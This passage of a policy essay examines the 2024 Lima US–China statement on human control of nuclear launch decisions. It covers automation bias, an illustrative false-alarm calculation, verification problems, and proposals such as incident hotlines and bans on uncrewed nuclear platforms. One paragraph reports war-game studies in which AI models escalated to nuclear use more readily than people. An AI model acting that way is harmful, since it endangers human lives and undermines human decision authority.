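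### Did the later agreements build on Lima?

The position attributed to Allen includes two predictions, that a promise about nuclear launch could come first and that other agreements could build on it. The first has held up well. Biden and Xi had earlier agreed at Woodside only to let experts discuss AI. Lima was the first time the two countries' leaders jointly stated a specific limit on what machines should do in war, and it came 22 months before the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026.

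There is much less evidence for the second. The subject has widened since Lima, from nuclear use to major military operations, as one would expect if each agreement made the next one easier. But neither China's September list nor its Shenzhen readout mentions Lima, and Bessent presented the November understanding as an achievement of Trump's trip. The new dialogue looks more like a revival of the Geneva talks, which took place six months before Lima. Trump and Xi also had their own reasons to seek cooperation, above all a trade truce that both wanted to keep. The September agreements could easily have happened without the Lima statement.

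The meeting with Putin is another reason for doubt. Meserole had hoped that norms agreed between China and the United States would spread to other countries, as he thought some nuclear norms had. In Shenzhen, the leaders of the two countries that shared the Lima principle discussed nuclear risk with the leader of the other large nuclear power. Croucher's account of the declaration contains no sign that they asked him to join the principle.

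Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text that repeated the Lima sentence or put nuclear command on the agenda of the AI dialogue would be better evidence for the second prediction than anything the two governments have produced so far.

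## How much does the commitment restrain?

Three weeks after Lima, Saltini and Pan (2024), two researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that a country could keep a promise of human control and still start a nuclear war by accident. They wrote that such promises would be "little more than an illusion of safety" unless each nuclear state also held the risk of an inadvertent launch below a fixed number. They did not want machines to decide, but they thought that ruling out a machine that launches by itself does little about the other ways AI could contribute to a mistaken launch.

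### Does it forbid anything anyone planned?

American officials who worked on the commitment do not claim that it stopped any plan to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that neither country was about to do so, The Edge Singapore reported. Chris McGuire suggested that the US make such a commitment while he was at the White House in mid-2021. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview, he recalled that Pentagon officials found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would let AI decide. He thinks the sentence got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because those officials had more pressing concerns.

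China's refusals before Lima suggest that the commitment restrains it at least somewhat, since a government has little reason to resist a promise it considers meaningless. But Beijing may have resisted for diplomatic reasons rather than to keep the option of automatic launch.

A better answer is that a government may want such a system later. McGuire counts only Russia as having one already, the Perimeter or "Dead Hand" system it inherited from the Soviet Union. He thinks Moscow keeps it because it does not trust its own people to carry out a launch order, not because it sees a great military advantage. Another government could want one if it came to doubt its officers or to fear an attack that killed its leaders. It is easier to get a promise from a government before it wants the system.

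American restraint doesn't depend on the promise, though. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, pointed out in the same interview that the United States could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago, without AI. It did not, because it treats nuclear use as a political decision for the president.

### The information behind the decision

The Lima statement covers who decides but not how that person learns of an attack. Shanahan describes several ways AI in NC3 could mislead a leader. One faulty model could pass its error to the next, and an adversary could introduce forged audio of a foreign leader or manipulate the signs of an attack. He is also concerned about AI agents, which act with little supervision, because he expects enforcing limits on an agent to be far harder than giving it a task. In their commentary for RSIS, Mennesson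 and Harjani thought it unrealistic to expect the United States and China to limit AI in NC3 while relations between them were so poor.

McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to improve early warning and detection greatly. Vaddi adds that software that merges intelligence a few minutes faster could give a president time to make a more prudent decision. If they are right, a broader commitment could leave leaders worse informed. That depends largely on how often the software is wrong and what people do when it is.

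### An illustrative false alarm

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days, and that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, one would expect about 1,000 false alarms and a single real attack, which the system would almost certainly detect. An alarm would therefore mean a real attack only about 0.1% of the time. Different assumptions change the result a great deal:

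| Assumption | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.1% |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 1% |
| A second, independent system of the same quality also gives an alarm | 50% |
| A crisis has raised the chance of attack that day to 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| A crisis has raised it to 1 in 100 | 91% |

Adding a second warning system helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. If one AI model interprets the data from both, a single error could produce both alarms. In the crisis figures, the same alarm is much more likely to be real because tension is high. But nobody can measure the chance of attack on a particular day, so a leader would have to guess it, even though it matters more than any other number in the calculation.

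Suppose the first alarm arrives in peacetime and the leader has minutes to act. The advisers know that the system catches 99% of attacks, a figure easily mistaken for the chance that this attack is real. The leader defers to the system and orders retaliation. The country has kept the Lima promise, because a person with the authority to refuse made the decision, but it has almost certainly started a nuclear war over a false alarm. Allen's 2022 example of a mistaken Chinese retaliation follows the same pattern.

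Something close to this happened in 1983, when the Soviet Union's Oko early warning system malfunctioned and reported an incoming American missile attack. Su and colleagues use the case to show the danger of relying on an immature, partly automated system. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, later explaining that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. A leader who defers to the machine gives up this kind of check, in which a person weighs what is on the screen against what he knows about war.

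Vaddi thinks people draw too much from such stories. Nuclear states have since worked to ensure that no single person is in Petrov's position, and he thinks Cold War-style false alarms and accidents are much less likely now, though still possible. He also accepts that AI could introduce new kinds of failure.

### How often would people defer?

Shanahan expects automation bias to be worst when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the bias arises because a machine's recommendation can look more precise and neutral than a colleague's. Saltini and Pan also warn of the opposite error, in which operators distrust the system so much that they hesitate when an attack is real. All of them treat automation bias as a serious danger, but none gives measurements of how often officers or leaders defer to a machine, so the size of the bias in a nuclear crisis remains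 uncertain.

However, a limit on the risk of an accidental launch would determine how rare deference must be. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping that risk below one in 10 million per year. The illustrative system gives a false alarm roughly every 1,000 days, so the remaining safeguards could all fail on at most one in about 3.7 million false alarms. If automatic cross-checks caught 999 of every 1,000 false alarms, people could wrongly act on at most one in about 3,700 of the rest. Deferring to 1% of them would exceed that limit more than thirtyfold.

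Saltini and Pan took this approach from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once mainly prescribed safety features. A 1975 study began to estimate the probability of whole chains of failures, and by 1986 the regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For NC3, an analyst would start with an event such as a false missile warning from an AI model, then estimate the chance that backup systems miss the error and that operators fail to check the original data.

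The method would at least expose weak safeguards that a promise of human control does not address. Saltini and Pan concede that it handles human and organisational failures poorly, and automation bias is a human failure. They also accept that governments might be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the promise guarantees.

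AI that recommends actions raises a further problem, because McGuire cites recent studies in which AI was much more willing than people to use nuclear weapons in war games. Vaddi replies that the result depends on what a game is designed to test, since some games require a nuclear strike so that players can practise limiting the war afterwards. One of the studies used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so its results may not apply to current systems.

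### What counts as control?

Su and colleagues doubt that any commitment to human control offers a meaningful safeguard without working definitions and technical benchmarks. Their concern has a precedent in China's position on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that China defines these weapons so narrowly that it can claim to support a ban while excluding from it the vast majority of systems any military might build.

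American views leave room for interpretation too. Vaddi imagines a president approving a general plan, and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding and striking their targets without further approval. The United States has no such nuclear delivery systems, but he can imagine people seeing benefits in them in 30 years. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but once a nuclear war has begun, he expects AI to make many decisions, perhaps including further nuclear strikes. The Lima statement does not specify whether "the decision to use nuclear weapons" means the first decision or every one. Vaddi reads the American defense act for fiscal 2025 as stricter, requiring a human action from each commander who receives authority to use the weapons.

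Joe Wang told Breaking Defense that the nonbinding American declaration of 2023 gave governments "some wiggle room", and similarly vague wording probably made the Lima sentence easier for Beijing to accept. That vagueness also makes the sentence nearly useless for settling a later dispute over whether either side has broken it.

### Trust without inspection

Saltini and Pan see no simple way to verify promises of human control, even if every nuclear state made them. A government that let inspectors examine its nuclear command software could still change it after they left.

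The best reply is that a promise needs less checking when nobody gains by breaking it. McGuire argues that removing the president from the first decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit, because the United States has already planned for an attack that kills its leaders. If China's leaders see their own position the same way, self-interest will keep both governments to the promise. Each could then trust the other to keep it, but the promise itself would restrain them little. This reasoning does not extend to early warning and decision support, where AI could bring a real military advantage.

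### Successors and other nuclear states

The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) warned within days of the meeting that Trump might keep the commitment or hold it back as a bargaining chip. The principle has so far remained American policy. Vaddi cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2026 that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and that no change was under consideration. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that China's readout of the September summit also called for AI to stay under human control. But each government seems to be following its own policy, and either could change it without consulting the other.

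The other nuclear states are a larger gap. Su and colleagues think the five recognised nuclear powers broadly accept human control as an unwritten norm, but the five have made no joint high-level declaration. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have not stated a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. About 100 countries attended the 2024 Seoul summit, and 60 adopted its language on human control, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

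Saltini and Pan wanted Washington and Beijing to reach a preliminary agreement first and then bring in others, partly through the reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That route looks less promising now. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome document.

### The case for a thin promise

Vaddi "wouldn't call it an agreement", but he counts it as a success that both governments' readouts included the same sentence. McGuire adds that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives one reason a stronger text would have been difficult: Beijing would see any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts partly because it never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United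 States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear testing within nine months of that crisis.

Even a weak promise can set a norm. Mennesson and Harjani think the commitment sent an important signal to all countries, including those without nuclear weapons. If China built an automatic launch system, it would have to hide the system or disown a principle that Xi affirmed in person. This discourages China from building one only if somebody might find out, so the commitment deters an open breach much better than a secret one.

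The promise also gives officials and experts a mandate to discuss a subject that China had avoided. Experts from the five recognised nuclear powers discussed how to make it work, according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface*. But Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, warned that overly general discussions of AI could be unproductive or even weaken the consensus on reducing nuclear risks. A single agreed sentence gives negotiators a narrower topic, which may be its most practical benefit.

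### Stronger terms

Several specialists have proposed ways to build on the Lima commitment. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published some of the most specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. A week later, neither government had publicly endorsed their proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

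| Proposed term | Likely cost | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working-level talks on military AI | Officials' time and some risk of revealing plans | It would know whether talks took place, but not whether they were candid |
| Shared definition of human control | Less freedom to interpret the promise | It could read the text but not observe the practice |
| Notification of AI incidents | Embarrassment and disclosure of weaknesses | It would know whether a message came, but not whether it was true |
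| No autonomous attacks on NC3 | Slower cyber operations | Rarely, because an intrusion seldom shows who or what ordered it |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | Little for the United States, more for Russia | Partly, because platforms are easier to see than warheads |
| Limits on AI in warning systems | Possibly slower or less accurate warning | Hardly at all |

In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories proposed official talks on military AI and more scientists and technical experts in the unofficial dialogues alongside them. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could host the official talks if the two governments put military systems on its agenda. Jiang would mainly want such talks to produce a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. Agreeing on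 a definition would probably require each country to reveal something about what it already automates.

Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack. The first country could then call to explain that the action was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would use such a line quickly. Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and she expects that in a crisis they would not respond until the top leaders had decided what to say, which could take days. Lonergan treats the incident channel agreed in September as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce the risk of misreading the other side, and notes that there is no way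 to enforce or verify it.

Sisson's proposal would allow an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 only if a person ordered it. Jiang wants explicit red lines against autonomous attacks on these systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare networks as well. Either rule would reduce the danger that a malfunctioning program starts a crisis. But the victim would have only minutes to work out whether a person had ordered the intrusion, and might not believe a denial.

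A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed platforms would restrain actual weapons. Su and colleagues recommend an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems while none is thought to be in operation. They suggest the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, since a state could otherwise claim its system was conventional. Negotiators would also need to distinguish these platforms from ballistic missiles, which are also uncrewed. McGuire would probably accept a "bright line" here for the foreseeable future, since such weapons may have marginal military benefit. Russia might object because the ban would apply to its Poseidon torpedo.

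Limits on AI in warning systems would do the most to address the false alarm in the example, but they are the hardest to negotiate. Perry World House sees one opening in the standards and testing practices for commercial AI, which are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. Su and colleagues instead expect each country to do much of the work on its own. A government could set stricter testing rules for AI in nuclear systems than for other software and require a way to shut down a faulty model. It could do this without the other side's consent, and it would have its own reasons to comply, since a false alarm in its warning system could lead it into a war by mistake.
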